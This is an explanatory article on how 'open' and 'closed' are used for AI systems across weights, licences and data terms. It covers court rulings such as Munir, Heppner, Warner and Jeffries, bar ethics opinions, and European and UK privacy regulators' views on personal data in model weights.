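# What "open" and "closed" mean in AI law, policy and research

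## The parts of an AI system that can be open or closed

Courts, regulators, companies and researchers call AI systems "open" or "closed", but the words have no agreed meaning. A lawyer who calls a chatbot "closed" usually means that client documents pasted into it stay confidential. A software developer who calls a model "open" may mean that its licence lets anyone change and share it. Export-control officials ask whether somebody has already published the technology. Many safety researchers ask whether the public can download the model, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled. These tests concern different parts of a system, and one product can pass some and fail others.

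### Weights, code, data and terms

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and adding it. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that hold what it has learned. The developer starts with nearly random numbers, runs the model over an enormous body of text (the training data), and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the base of its R1 model on 14.8 trillion text fragments, according to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on what they disclose. The finished model has 671 billion weights.

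The code includes training code, which adjusts the model's weights, and inference code, which is much shorter and uses the finished weights to compute an answer to a question. Anyone with the weights and some inference code can run the model without seeing the training data or training code. Checking what went into the model, or rebuilding it from scratch, also requires the training data and training code.

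An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and everybody else uses the model through a hosted service. A hosted service runs the model on a provider's computers, and people reach it through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. A local model runs on computers that the user controls, so no outside provider receives the user's inputs, such as text, files and images.

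An open-weight model can run on the user's own computers or on someone else's. Any company with enough computers can download such a model and sell access to it. Microsoft, for example, offers open-weight models on its cloud through a firm called Fireworks AI, and customers of that service send their inputs to another company's machines.

Two kinds of legal document apply, and people often confuse them. A licence covers the weights or the code and sets out what a recipient may do with a copy. Provider terms cover a hosted service and include the terms of use, the privacy policy and, for business customers, a data processing contract. They govern what happens to inputs, including retention (the provider's storage of inputs and outputs after it has given the answer) and training (the provider's use of inputs to improve its models). Provider terms often differ between the consumer and enterprise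 tiers of a service, even when both tiers use the same model.

### One prompt by two routes

Suppose a firm is considering buying Fabrikam, a fictional company from Microsoft's examples, and an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise Fabrikam's finances. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, the prompt goes first to an orchestrator, a program on Microsoft's servers that coordinates safety checks and logs the exchange. If web search is on, Copilot then writes a few short queries, here "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", and sends them to the Bing search engine without naming the employee or the firm. The queries include Fabrikam's name but don't mention the planned purchase. Bing operates outside the Microsoft 365 service and under different terms.

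Next, the orchestrator passes the prompt and the search results to the model. *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, by the barrister Peter Fields, describes this stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, fragments about the size of a syllable or a short word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model applies its weights to those numbers and produces an answer one token at a time. Answering does not change the weights, so the model itself keeps no copy of the document.

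The provider may well keep a copy of the prompt and answer. Before Copilot returns the answer, Microsoft stores both in Exchange, its email system. Microsoft's retention guidance explains that they sit in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, where the employer's compliance staff can search them. The employer decides how long they stay. Even under a policy of deleting after one day, a message can take 16 days to disappear, and a legal hold on the mailbox suspends deletion. Fields is wrong to write that Copilot's enterprise terms bar the provider from retaining the data, because Microsoft retains it on the customer's behalf and under the customer's settings.

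It also isn't obvious whose computers run the model. Microsoft states that the data does not leave the company when it runs the model on its own Azure cloud. It can also use a subprocessor, an outside company that handles the data for Microsoft under its contract. *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, announced that models running on OpenAI's own infrastructure would switch on for eligible customers on 24 July 2026 unless an administrator opted out. David Berry's analyst note, *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (2026), confirms that the switch happened, though Azure remains the default. A firm that did not opt out may therefore now be sending some Copilot prompts to OpenAI, though the contract still limits what OpenAI may do with them.

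The local route is shorter. The firm downloads DeepSeek's weights once and loads them on its own server, so the employee's question about Fabrikam travels no further than the firm's internal network. The server does the same kind of arithmetic and returns the answer. DeepSeek collects nothing because the user never contacts its servers, as the technology site BGR pointed out in January 2025. The firm's own software determines whether a log exists. If the firm adds web search, however, the queries leave its network, as they do with Copilot. The full R1 model also takes up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold, so people with modest hardware have to run smaller and weaker versions.

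### Six properties that people call "open"

At least six separate facts about a system can earn it the word:

- Access: anyone may use the service, perhaps after making an account.
- Weights: the public can download them.
- Licence: its terms leave people free to use, change and share the model.
- Disclosure: the developer has revealed the training data and the code.
- Retention: the provider keeps the inputs.
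- Training on inputs: the provider uses them to improve its models.

Access, weights, licence and disclosure concern what the developer releases, while retention and training on inputs concern what the provider collects from users. This difference causes much of the confusion, because people usually use "open" as praise when a developer shares something, but as a warning when users share their data.

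Four common ways of using AI compare as follows, on the terms in force in late 2026.

| Property | ChatGPT, consumer tier | Microsoft Copilot Chat, work account | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's weights on a firm's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use it | Yes, even without signing in | No, it needs a work or school account | Yes, with an account | No, only people the firm admits |
| The public can download the weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
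| The licence leaves people free to use, change and share the model | No | No | Yes for the weights; separate terms cover the app | Yes |
| The developer discloses training data and code | No | No | Data no, code in part | Data no, code in part |
| An outside provider keeps inputs | Yes, until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Yes, for a period the customer sets | Yes, in China, while the account exists | No |
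| An outside provider trains on inputs | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |

Several cells in the table need qualification. ChatGPT's retention period comes from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which says the company may keep deleted material longer for legal, security or fraud reasons. Deletion also does not remove text that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account for use in training. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers British users, has the same terms.

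According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training on users' conversations is on by default for the Free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans. Users can opt out, but a whole conversation may still be used for training if they click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, or if they use OpenAI's special-access programme for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company does not train on data from the business versions of ChatGPT or the API unless the customer opts in.

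Microsoft states that it does not train foundation models, the large general models underneath its products, on Copilot Chat prompts from people signed in with a work or school account. It also tells users that their employer's IT administrator can read the logged prompts, so the exchange is confidential from the public but not from the employer. The consumer Copilot app, for people with personal accounts, has a different privacy page, which also states that Microsoft does not train foundation models on prompts or files. A consumer product therefore does not necessarily train on inputs, and the name "Copilot" alone does not identify which terms apply.

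DeepSeek's app has the clearest terms. DeepSeek stores personal data in China, keeps inputs for as long as the user has an account, and uses them to train its models (DeepSeek, 2026). Some governments have acted against the app for such reasons. Users can switch training off, according to cncsmonster's blog post *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, which quotes the relevant clause of the terms of use. The Chinese version, *DeepSeek API 会用我的数据训练模型吗?*, adds that DeepSeek's API terms don't settle whether it trains on API data, and that the weights carry the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice in copies. A personal blog is weak evidence of what contract terms mean, and a firm with sensitive data would want DeepSeek's answer in writing. There is no doubt about the licence, because DeepSeek released R1 under it in January 2025.

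DeepSeek's models differ most from the usual idea of an "open" model in what the company discloses. Anyone can download the weights of R1, and DeepSeek has published papers and inference code. But it has given only totals and general descriptions of the training data, so nobody outside the company can list what the data included. The Stanford report could not find even the name of the crawler, the program that collects web pages for training.

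### How far the properties vary independently

The rows on weights and on training show all four combinations. The public cannot download the weights behind ChatGPT or Copilot, but OpenAI trains on ChatGPT inputs by default, while Microsoft does not train on Copilot inputs. The public can download DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek trains on what people type into its app, but a firm that runs the weights itself sends DeepSeek nothing. Knowing only that a model is open-weight is therefore not enough to tell what will happen to a document, nor does a service's protection of documents show whether the weights are public.

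A company can retain user data from an AI product without training on it, as Microsoft does with Copilot prompts. OpenAI may keep ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but does not train on them. If a user turns off training in ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI still stores all their saved conversations.

How open a deployment is to the public can differ sharply from how open its weights are. The DeepSeek model on a firm's server is about as private as a deployment can be, but its weights are the most widely available of the four. Almost anyone can use the app, but users cannot check whether the weights on DeepSeek's servers match the published files.

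The parts are not fully independent of each other. In these four cases the licence is as open as the weights, but the two can differ elsewhere. Meta, for example, lets people download the weights of its Llama models under a licence that restricts some uses. An outside firm can run a model locally only if the developer has provided the weights, so downloadable weights make the most private kind of use possible. Most people who use DeepSeek's models through its app do not get that privacy.

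### "Open AI" and OpenAI

The name of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adds to the confusion because "an open AI tool" and "an OpenAI tool" sound the same in speech. The models in ChatGPT are closed-weight, but in August 2025 OpenAI also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run without sending any text to the company. Readers therefore can't infer any of the six properties from the company's name, and since that release "OpenAI's models" has covered both open-weight and closed-weight models.

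In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a British immigration ruling, the Upper Tribunal called ChatGPT "open source" and Microsoft Copilot "closed source", although both use OpenAI's closed-weight models.

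## Courts and bar associations: "closed" means that inputs stay confidential

The tribunal's labels refer to whether a client's documents stay confidential once a lawyer has put them into the tool. Lawyers in several countries now use "open" and "closed" in this way. The labels are wrong as descriptions of weights or licences, but the judges weren't considering those.

### Why lawyers want such a word

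Privilege is the right to keep certain communications out of evidence, and English law has two kinds. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026), legal advice privilege protects exchanges between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice. Litigation privilege protects exchanges with third parties if the main purpose is to prepare for a lawsuit that has started or is reasonably expected. Both apply only to confidential exchanges. A client who loses confidentiality in a document may have to hand it to the other side and cannot get the privilege back.

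Lawyers also owe their clients a duty of confidentiality that is separate from the rules of evidence, and a regulator can discipline them for breaching it even if no court ever sees the document. A lawyer therefore needs to know whether a chatbot will keep a draft contract confidential before pasting it in. A large firm can't expect every junior to read the provider's terms, so it tells staff which tools are safe, and "closed" is a useful shorthand for those tools.

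The South African lawyer Vanessa Jacklin-Levin gives the most careful version of this usage in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* (2026). She writes that a system should be "closed in a legal and contractual sense", not only a technical one, and sets three conditions: a contract binds the provider to keep inputs confidential, the provider does not train on them, and the organisation strictly controls who inside it has access. None of these conditions concerns the model's weights. The same closed-weight model can fail them in a consumer tier and meet them in an enterprise tier. An open-weight model on a firm's own server meets the first two automatically.

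Meeting all three still does not make an exchange privileged. An AI model is not a lawyer, so a client who asks one for legal advice is probably not having a lawyer-client communication, however well the provider guards the text. Lawyers who use such a tool themselves may be able to claim privilege under the "working papers" rule. Osborne Clarke explains that this rule can protect a lawyer's drafts even if the client never receives them, but warns that the courts have not fully settled how far it goes. English courts also count only some of a company's employees as the "client", so an exchange between an enterprise tool and somebody outside that group may get no legal advice privilege. Using a tool that is "closed" in the lawyers' sense therefore does not destroy existing privilege, but it can't make an unprivileged exchange privileged.

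### Where the vocabulary came from

American bar associations publish ethics opinions, which advise lawyers on how professional rules apply to new situations. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2024-5, issued on 7 August 2024, distinguished "closed" systems from others in its discussion of confidentiality, according to the NY Daily Record (2024). A summary by the legal-technology company Ezel says that a footnote defines "open" systems as those that share inputs with third parties, and that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into one. *New York City Bar on AI Ethics*, a summary by another vendor, Clearbrief, describes "closed" systems as those that keep information within a firm's protected databases. It adds that even with the client's consent, a lawyer should leave out details that identify the client.

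The American Bar Association had chosen a different term a few days earlier. Its Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, required lawyers to get informed consent before putting client information into "self-learning" tools, because a tool that learns from one client's information might later reveal it in an answer to someone else.

Oregon's bar then combined the two ideas in Formal Opinion 2025-205. According to a summary in the board papers of the Oregon State Bar (2025), "open" models store inputs and learn from them, while "closed" models keep a lawyer's data separate and limit access to it. Lawyers who use an "open" model must get consent or anonymise the material, and those who use a "closed" one must still read the vendor's contract.

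These definitions can classify the same tool differently. New York's test is whether a tool shares inputs, the American Bar Association's is whether it learns from them, and Oregon's combines storage and learning. Copilot Chat with a work account stores prompts, but Microsoft does not train on them, so it is closed under the American Bar Association's test. Its status under New York's is less clear. If Microsoft sends a prompt to OpenAI as its subprocessor, a literal reading could treat that as sharing the input with a third party. A more practical reading would not, because the contract binds OpenAI to confidentiality. The practical reading seems better, since otherwise almost every cloud service would be "open", but the term "third party" does not by itself imply it.

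In England the word appeared earlier, in December 2023, when senior judges issued AI guidance to their colleagues. In a message reprinted in the Inner Temple Library's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), they warned that the public versions of these tools are "open in nature". New Law Journal's *Judges advised on AI* (2023) quotes a stronger phrase from the same guidance, that judges should see anything they put into a public chatbot as "published to all the world".

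The warning became narrower as judges got their own AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance*, an early text from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, told judges to treat all AI tools as capable of making inputs public until there were tools designed for the courts. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat on judges' devices as a "private AI tool". By October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) limited the warning to "public AI tools".

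In that October text, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also gave a factual reason for caution, telling judges that public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other users. Whether or not this is true, it fits awkwardly with the advice that follows. The Judiciary recommended switching off chat history, because this should stop training and lead to permanent deletion after 30 days, but then told judges to assume disclosure anyway. The instruction is reasonable, since a judge with Copilot on a work laptop loses little by avoiding ChatGPT, but it is much weaker as evidence of where a document goes.

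### What happened in *Munir*

Lawyers usually call the Upper Tribunal's case *Munir*, after Fiza Munir, a student who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. The judges dealt with two unrelated matters together, and the uploads to ChatGPT happened in the one that did not involve her. In both, the tribunal used its *Hamid* jurisdiction, a power to examine whether lawyers who appear before it have behaved properly and to report them to their regulators.

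Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser and solicitor, had filed grounds of appeal that relied on a case called *Horleston*, which does not exist. The reference he gave belongs to an equal pay dispute. He first denied using AI, but by the hearing his best guess was that he had accidentally clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search. When the judges asked how he used ChatGPT at his firm, he said he had pasted in draft emails explaining Home Office decisions to clients, to improve the wording, and had uploaded Home Office decision letters to get summaries. He said he now saw this as a data breach and would tell the clients and two regulators.

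In a single paragraph (21), the Upper Tribunal observed that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain", which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It added that lawyers could use "closed source" tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" for summaries without these risks.

The tribunal put the point more strongly in paragraph 60, which the headnote repeats almost word for word. It replaced "client letters and decision letters" with "confidential documents". Where it had earlier advised consulting the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, it now said that the conduct should be referred there. It also left out the sentence about Copilot, so a lawyer who reads only the headnote will read that ChatGPT is "open-source" but won't learn what the tribunal regarded as a safe alternative.

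Neither outcome depended on the remark. The tribunal said that it would have referred Mohammed over the false citation if he had not already reported himself. It referred Munir's solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, to the Solicitors Regulation Authority for false citations in grounds that his brother had drafted and for failing to supervise him. The judges described that case as mainly about supervision. Nobody had claimed privilege over the emails or letters, and no opponent was trying to obtain them. Lawyers call such a remark *obiter*, meaning that later courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

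It also rests on few established facts. The judgment contains no finding about which tier of ChatGPT Mohammed used, whether he had switched training off, or what OpenAI's terms allowed. It's hard to see how the decision letters could have been privileged, because they came from the Home Office, the other side in the dispute. His draft emails to clients are more likely to have been privileged. The judges also didn't specify which version of Microsoft Copilot they meant, though they may have meant the one on their own devices. Burges Salmon's *AI and privilege* notes that the judgment does not mention the October guidance, though "in the public domain" is close in meaning to "published to all the world".

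### From a remark to a rule

The tribunal decided the case in November 2025 and published its decision on 19 February 2026. Within weeks, law firms were writing to their clients about it. DAC Beachcroft said it was the first time an English court or tribunal had addressed the issue directly. That is fair, and the novelty explains why a single paragraph of the decision drew so much attention.

Some of the notes cautioned that the tribunal's remark had limited legal weight. Osborne Clarke pointed out that nobody had asked the tribunal to decide whether any particular material had lost its privilege, and that the High Court need not follow the remark. In the Law Gazette, the solicitor Peter Lee called it an observation rather than a binding ruling. Lee was also one of the few to correct the tribunal's terminology. He explained that "open-source" properly describes software whose licence lets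 anyone inspect, modify and reuse the code, and that readers should take the term in the judgment to mean public or consumer tools.

Others dropped the qualifications. Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click* (2026) listed as a key takeaway that uploading confidential material to public AI waives privilege. The same firm's *Further developments with generative AI and legal professional privilege* reported that the tribunal had "held" this and that the answer was "a resounding yes". Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away* treated the case as the test case English lawyers had been waiting for. In a test case, two sides normally argue the disputed point, but that did not happen here.

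Some firms kept the tribunal's terms but redefined them. For Slaughter and May, "open source" tools retain, store and train on inputs, and "closed source" tools do not train on them. Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* similarly defines "open-source" tools by storage and training, and says that "closed-source" ones often do neither. These definitions explain the tribunal's concern better than its own labels do, but they don't fit its examples very well. Copilot Chat stores prompts, as consumer ChatGPT does, so the two differ in training and in who controls the stored copy. If a ChatGPT user opts out of training, the tool still retains inputs but doesn't train on them, so under Slaughter and May's definitions it is not quite "open source" and is arguably "closed source".

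A respectable legal argument supports the tribunal's conclusion without relying on its claim about the internet. Osborne Clarke borrows it from patent law, where an invention counts as public once its owner has told even one person who is free to use the information, though telling someone in confidence doesn't count. On this approach, a lawyer who gives a document to an AI company without restricting what the company may do with it has disclosed it to the public, even if no one else ever reads it. But the firm suggests that the High Court could distinguish between posting a document on the internet and entering it into a tool, and could find that the document remains confidential. Under either view, a court might consider the settings each user had chosen, or it might prefer one strict rule because that is easier to apply.

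The patent argument seems to support the tribunal's result better, but it makes that result depend on the provider's obligations, so lawyers have to go back to the contract. Whether ChatGPT is "open source" is irrelevant to the argument.

### The Chancellor's caution

Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court and one of England's most senior civil judges, discussed the subject in a speech to the City of London Law Society on 22 April 2026, which the judiciary published as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). The week before, he had asked public ChatGPT about a builder who had broken a window. The answer covered negligence, breach of contract and the small claims track, and offered a more precise view if he supplied more facts. He observed that privilege would have covered the whole exchange if the adviser had been a lawyer.

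He took no position on whether the law should extend privilege to such advice. Anyone arguing that it should would have to deal with the Supreme Court's refusal, in *Prudential* (2013), to extend it to tax accountants. On confidentiality, he quoted paragraph 60 of *Munir*. He thought that, on the current approach, privilege would not seem to attach to exchanges with public systems, because they do not appear to be confidential. But he said there might be more to say about "the precise factual position of information entered into these public systems", though nobody could assume that confidentiality survives.

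Birss was much more guarded than the tribunal he quoted, which stated as fact that documents end up on the internet. He said only that a lawyer cannot count on their staying private. In his own words he used "public" and "secure" rather than "open source" and "closed source". He found it hard to see how a client's privilege could suffer if a lawyer used a secure system to help advise the client, since lawyers have always been free to consult textbooks. Judges have two such systems, a secure form of Copilot and one that the courts service and the Ministry of Justice built in-house.

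Slaughter and May nonetheless cited the speech as consistent with the tribunal's decision, and Capital Law also presented the two together. The speech and the decision agree on the practical advice but differ on the facts, and the speech is not a ruling. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI, privilege and the courts*, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, has also updated its guidance and taken a careful approach.

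No English court appears to have ruled on the point since. Solicitors Journal's *AI use and legal professional privilege risk* found no Employment Tribunal authority and relied on the same paragraph. In November 2026 Jacklin-Levin still cited *Munir* to South African readers as the British authority, misdating it to April 2026. She reported that the tribunal had "held" that a lawyer waived privilege by uploading client letters.

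### Two American rulings on the same day

The two most cited American rulings on chatbot records both date from 10 February 2026. One concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him, and he claimed that they were privileged.

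Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim from the bench that day and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Claude is not a lawyer, and that was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege, the nearest American equivalent of legal advice privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, based on Anthropic's privacy policy. Under that policy, the company collected inputs and outputs, used them for training, and reserved the right to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Heppner could therefore have had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

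Rakoff could rely on the facts in the policy, so he did not need to call Claude "open" or "closed". *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research* (Del Pizzo and Singh, 2026), written for the American Bar Association, suggests that a court might decide differently if the tool did not train on inputs or claim a right to keep them, or if a lawyer had directed its use. Rakoff himself allowed that the result might differ if a client used a tool at a lawyer's direction, since the tool might then resemble a professional who assists the lawyer. It is less clear how he would treat enterprise terms. In a footnote, he wrote that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude, just as he would have by telling any other third party. If sharing information with a third party is enough to lose privilege, a contract with stronger confidentiality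 terms might not help.

In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing in an employment dispute without a lawyer, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026). He found that the request was late and that the material had little or no relevance. He also found that it was protected as work product, under a separate American rule that covers material someone prepares for litigation. The defendants argued that Warner had waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", and that a person waives the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

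The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Patti was applying the rule for work product, which is more forgiving than the rule for attorney-client privilege, and he cited earlier decisions that giving confidential material to any third party usually waives that privilege. Heppner also lost on work product, but only because his lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy, so the question of waiver never arose. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) nevertheless describes an emerging split. It notes that a Colorado judge in *Morgan v. V2X* sided with Patti in March, partly because the civil rules protect a party's own preparation as well as a lawyer's.

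*Warner* seems irreconcilable with the English tribunal's view of the facts. If typing into ChatGPT placed text on the internet, the text could easily reach an opponent, and Patti's test would point towards waiver. He treated the program as closer to a word processor and found no waiver, although the English tribunal used the same consumer chatbot as its example of an "open source" tool.

### The Kansas order

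A court order in *Jeffries v. Harcros* used the words "open" and "closed." People living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City sued its present and past owners over emissions. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery, and a protective order limits what the recipients may do with them. The original protective order in this case covered only documents marked confidential. A party that wanted to put them into an AI tool had to tell the other parties which tool and let them object. The tool had to run in a secure environment, nobody could train it on the documents unless it was used only for this lawsuit, and everything had to be deleted at the end.

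The US District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (March 2026), used "closed AI Tools" as shorthand for tools that meet such conditions. "Open AI Tools" meant public or "open loop" tools, but the judge, Angel Mitchell, did not explain "open loop". In engineering it means a system without feedback, which is nearly the opposite of a tool that keeps learning from its users. Her definition of "closed" is much more useful, because a party can check a product against it. It is also less strict than some lawyers assume, since it allows a tool to hold documents until the case ends, while Akin Gump tells businesses that courts want "zero data retention".

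The owners asked Mitchell to extend these rules to every document in discovery, confidential or not. They mainly argued that an "open" tool continually improves itself with what users submit, making it practically impossible to get a document back or delete it at the end of the case. Retrieval matters because parties who hand over thousands of files sometimes include a privileged one by mistake and are entitled to ask for its return. The owners also cited the risk of data breaches at a chemical plant, which counts as critical infrastructure, and European privacy law, which applied to two of the defendants.

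The residents replied that these harms were speculative, that no cybersecurity expert had given evidence, and that losing cheap tools would raise their costs. Mitchell sided with the owners, noting that the residents had not estimated the extra cost and had never directly answered the argument about deletion. The order therefore rests on a technical claim that went largely unchallenged, which makes it weak authority for how chatbots in general handle data. Mitchell also tied her conclusion to the risks in this case.

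Under her order, a resident's lawyer may not ask a consumer chatbot to summarise a non-confidential email, even though the owners conceded that anyone could still lawfully post the non-confidential documents on a website, give them to journalists or attach them to a court filing. The residents made this point, but Mitchell found it unpersuasive. She wrote that AI tools create the opportunity for a "centralized repository" that makes information available on an unprecedented scale, and that nobody can effectively claw the information back.

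That reply is not very convincing, since a document on a public website is at least as available and often just as hard to take back. Her other argument is better. Few litigants post an opponent's entire production online, but many would readily upload all of it to a chatbot, including the large share that is irrelevant to the case. If companies expected this, they might hand over less or redact more, so a rule that keeps the material in controlled systems encourages them to produce it in full. This is a sensible reason to restrict bulk uploads, whether or not the tool trains on what it receives.

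The order is harder to apply to tools that fit neither description, such as consumer ChatGPT with training switched off. It is still a public tool, but the owners' argument about continual learning no longer applies to it. A party who wanted to use it would have to give notice and see whether anyone objected. An open-weight model is easier to classify. If the residents' lawyers ran gpt-oss-120b on their own secure server and wiped the files afterwards, it would qualify in Kansas as a "closed AI Tool".

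## Privacy regulators: who holds the personal data, and whether the model contains it

A law firm that runs gpt-oss-120b on its own server can satisfy the Kansas order, but a privacy regulator would also want to know what the downloaded file contains. Developers train large language models on text about enormous numbers of people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer, and a model can reproduce some of that text from its weights.

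The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies across the EU. The United Kingdom has a very similar version. Both cover personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions.

An organisation that wants to use a model therefore needs to find out who receives and keeps the inputs, and whether anyone could extract personal data from the weights. A single open/closed label combines these questions, although the option that is better on one is often worse on the other. Running an open-weight model locally keeps the inputs private, but anyone can download the same weights and try to extract data from them. With a hosted closed-weight model, the provider receives the inputs, but outsiders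 cannot download the weights.

### How personal data gets into weights

Weights do not usually contain records that someone could look up. But if a passage appears many times in the training data, or is very unusual, the model may learn it closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, lists duplicates and rare entries among the warning signs in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte* mentions a version of ChatGPT that gave out a person's name, address and telephone number.

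A model can reveal whose data it was trained on even if it never repeats any of that data. The CNIL describes a model that learns to recognise household appliances from electricity readings. If only a few households in the training data own a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about them than about households outside the training data that own it. An outsider could use that difference to work out whose readings the developer had collected, which is called a membership inference attack.

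### The European test for an anonymous model

The EU's national privacy regulators issue joint opinions through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the Board whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The national regulators had no common position. In December the Board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case.

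The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but some models can never count as anonymous, because their developers designed them to give out personal data. The Board's example is a model that imitates a particular person's voice. For any other model, a regulator considers whether someone who has the weights could extract personal data from them directly, and whether someone who can only ask the model questions could obtain it in an answer, deliberately or by accident. The model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each is "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used.

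When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else, including people who were not meant to have access. They weigh the cost and time of an attack, the technology available, and any other information an attacker might have. A model judged anonymous today can lose that status as extraction techniques improve, so the CNIL tells developers to repeat their analysis regularly.

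Public availability makes the test harder to pass. The EDPB contrasts a publicly available model, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods, with an internal one that only employees can reach, and allows regulators to expect different levels of testing. But "publicly available" could describe both ChatGPT, which the public can only send prompts to, and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download. The difference matters because, as the Board notes, limiting a model's outputs may not stop someone who has the model from extracting data directly. A developer that publishes weights has to show that the weights would withstand such extraction. This might be possible for a small model trained on carefully anonymised text, but it would be much harder for a large one trained on web pages.

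The CNIL assesses a model separately from the system around it. A provider whose model is not anonymous can put it behind access limits and output filters. If attack tests then show that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR. One condition is that no user, even a malicious one, can reach or recover the model itself. The provider of a hosted closed-weight model can try to meet this condition, but it's hard to see how a developer that has posted its weights online could.

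A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB says that asserting anonymity is not enough, and that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. According to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the regulator and its partners are building a tool to audit models for privacy. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the CNIL writes that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. Anyone who downloads one should therefore assume that the GDPR applies to it, unless the developer can show otherwise.

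### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

The Irish regulator also asked what happens if a developer had no legal basis for using people's data in training. The EDPB's answer depends on whether the model still contains the data and who is using the model.

If the model is anonymous by the time anyone uses it, the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful. The GDPR would still cover any new personal data that users type in. If the data remains in the model and the developer keeps using it, regulators decide case by case how far the earlier breach affects that use.

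The most important case for open-weight models is when a different organisation deploys a model that still contains the data. Regulators should then ask whether that organisation appropriately checked that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. The Board expects a more thorough check where using the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. A deployer that relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires weighing its own interests against those of the people affected, must also take the original breach into account.

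Regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase unlawfully used data. If the data cannot be erased, they can order it to erase the model, provided the order is proportionate. The opinion gives regulators a framework for future decisions and does not rule on any particular model. It carries far more weight than the tribunal's remark in *Munir*, because the authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote it together.

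### The British regulator's "open-access" and "closed-access" models

The *Munir* tribunal wanted such uploads referred to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which has proposed a different vocabulary. OpenUK (2024), which represents Britain's open-source industry, had asked the ICO to define open source and lesser degrees of openness because people were misapplying the term. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* of August 2024, the ICO suggested that "closed" and "open" may be "a false dichotomy", since developers release different parts of a model on different conditions. It prefers "open-access" when anyone can get the weights or any other element that allows fundamental changes to the model. This term is close in meaning to "open-weight".

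The ICO drew the distinction to decide who is responsible. An organisation that adapts an "open-access" model on its own computers will probably be a controller separate from the developer. With a "closed-access" model, the customer often can't see or influence the choices that shaped the model, such as which training data to use. The ICO therefore thinks the developer and customer will often be joint controllers, meaning they decide together how and why to use the data and must agree who does what.

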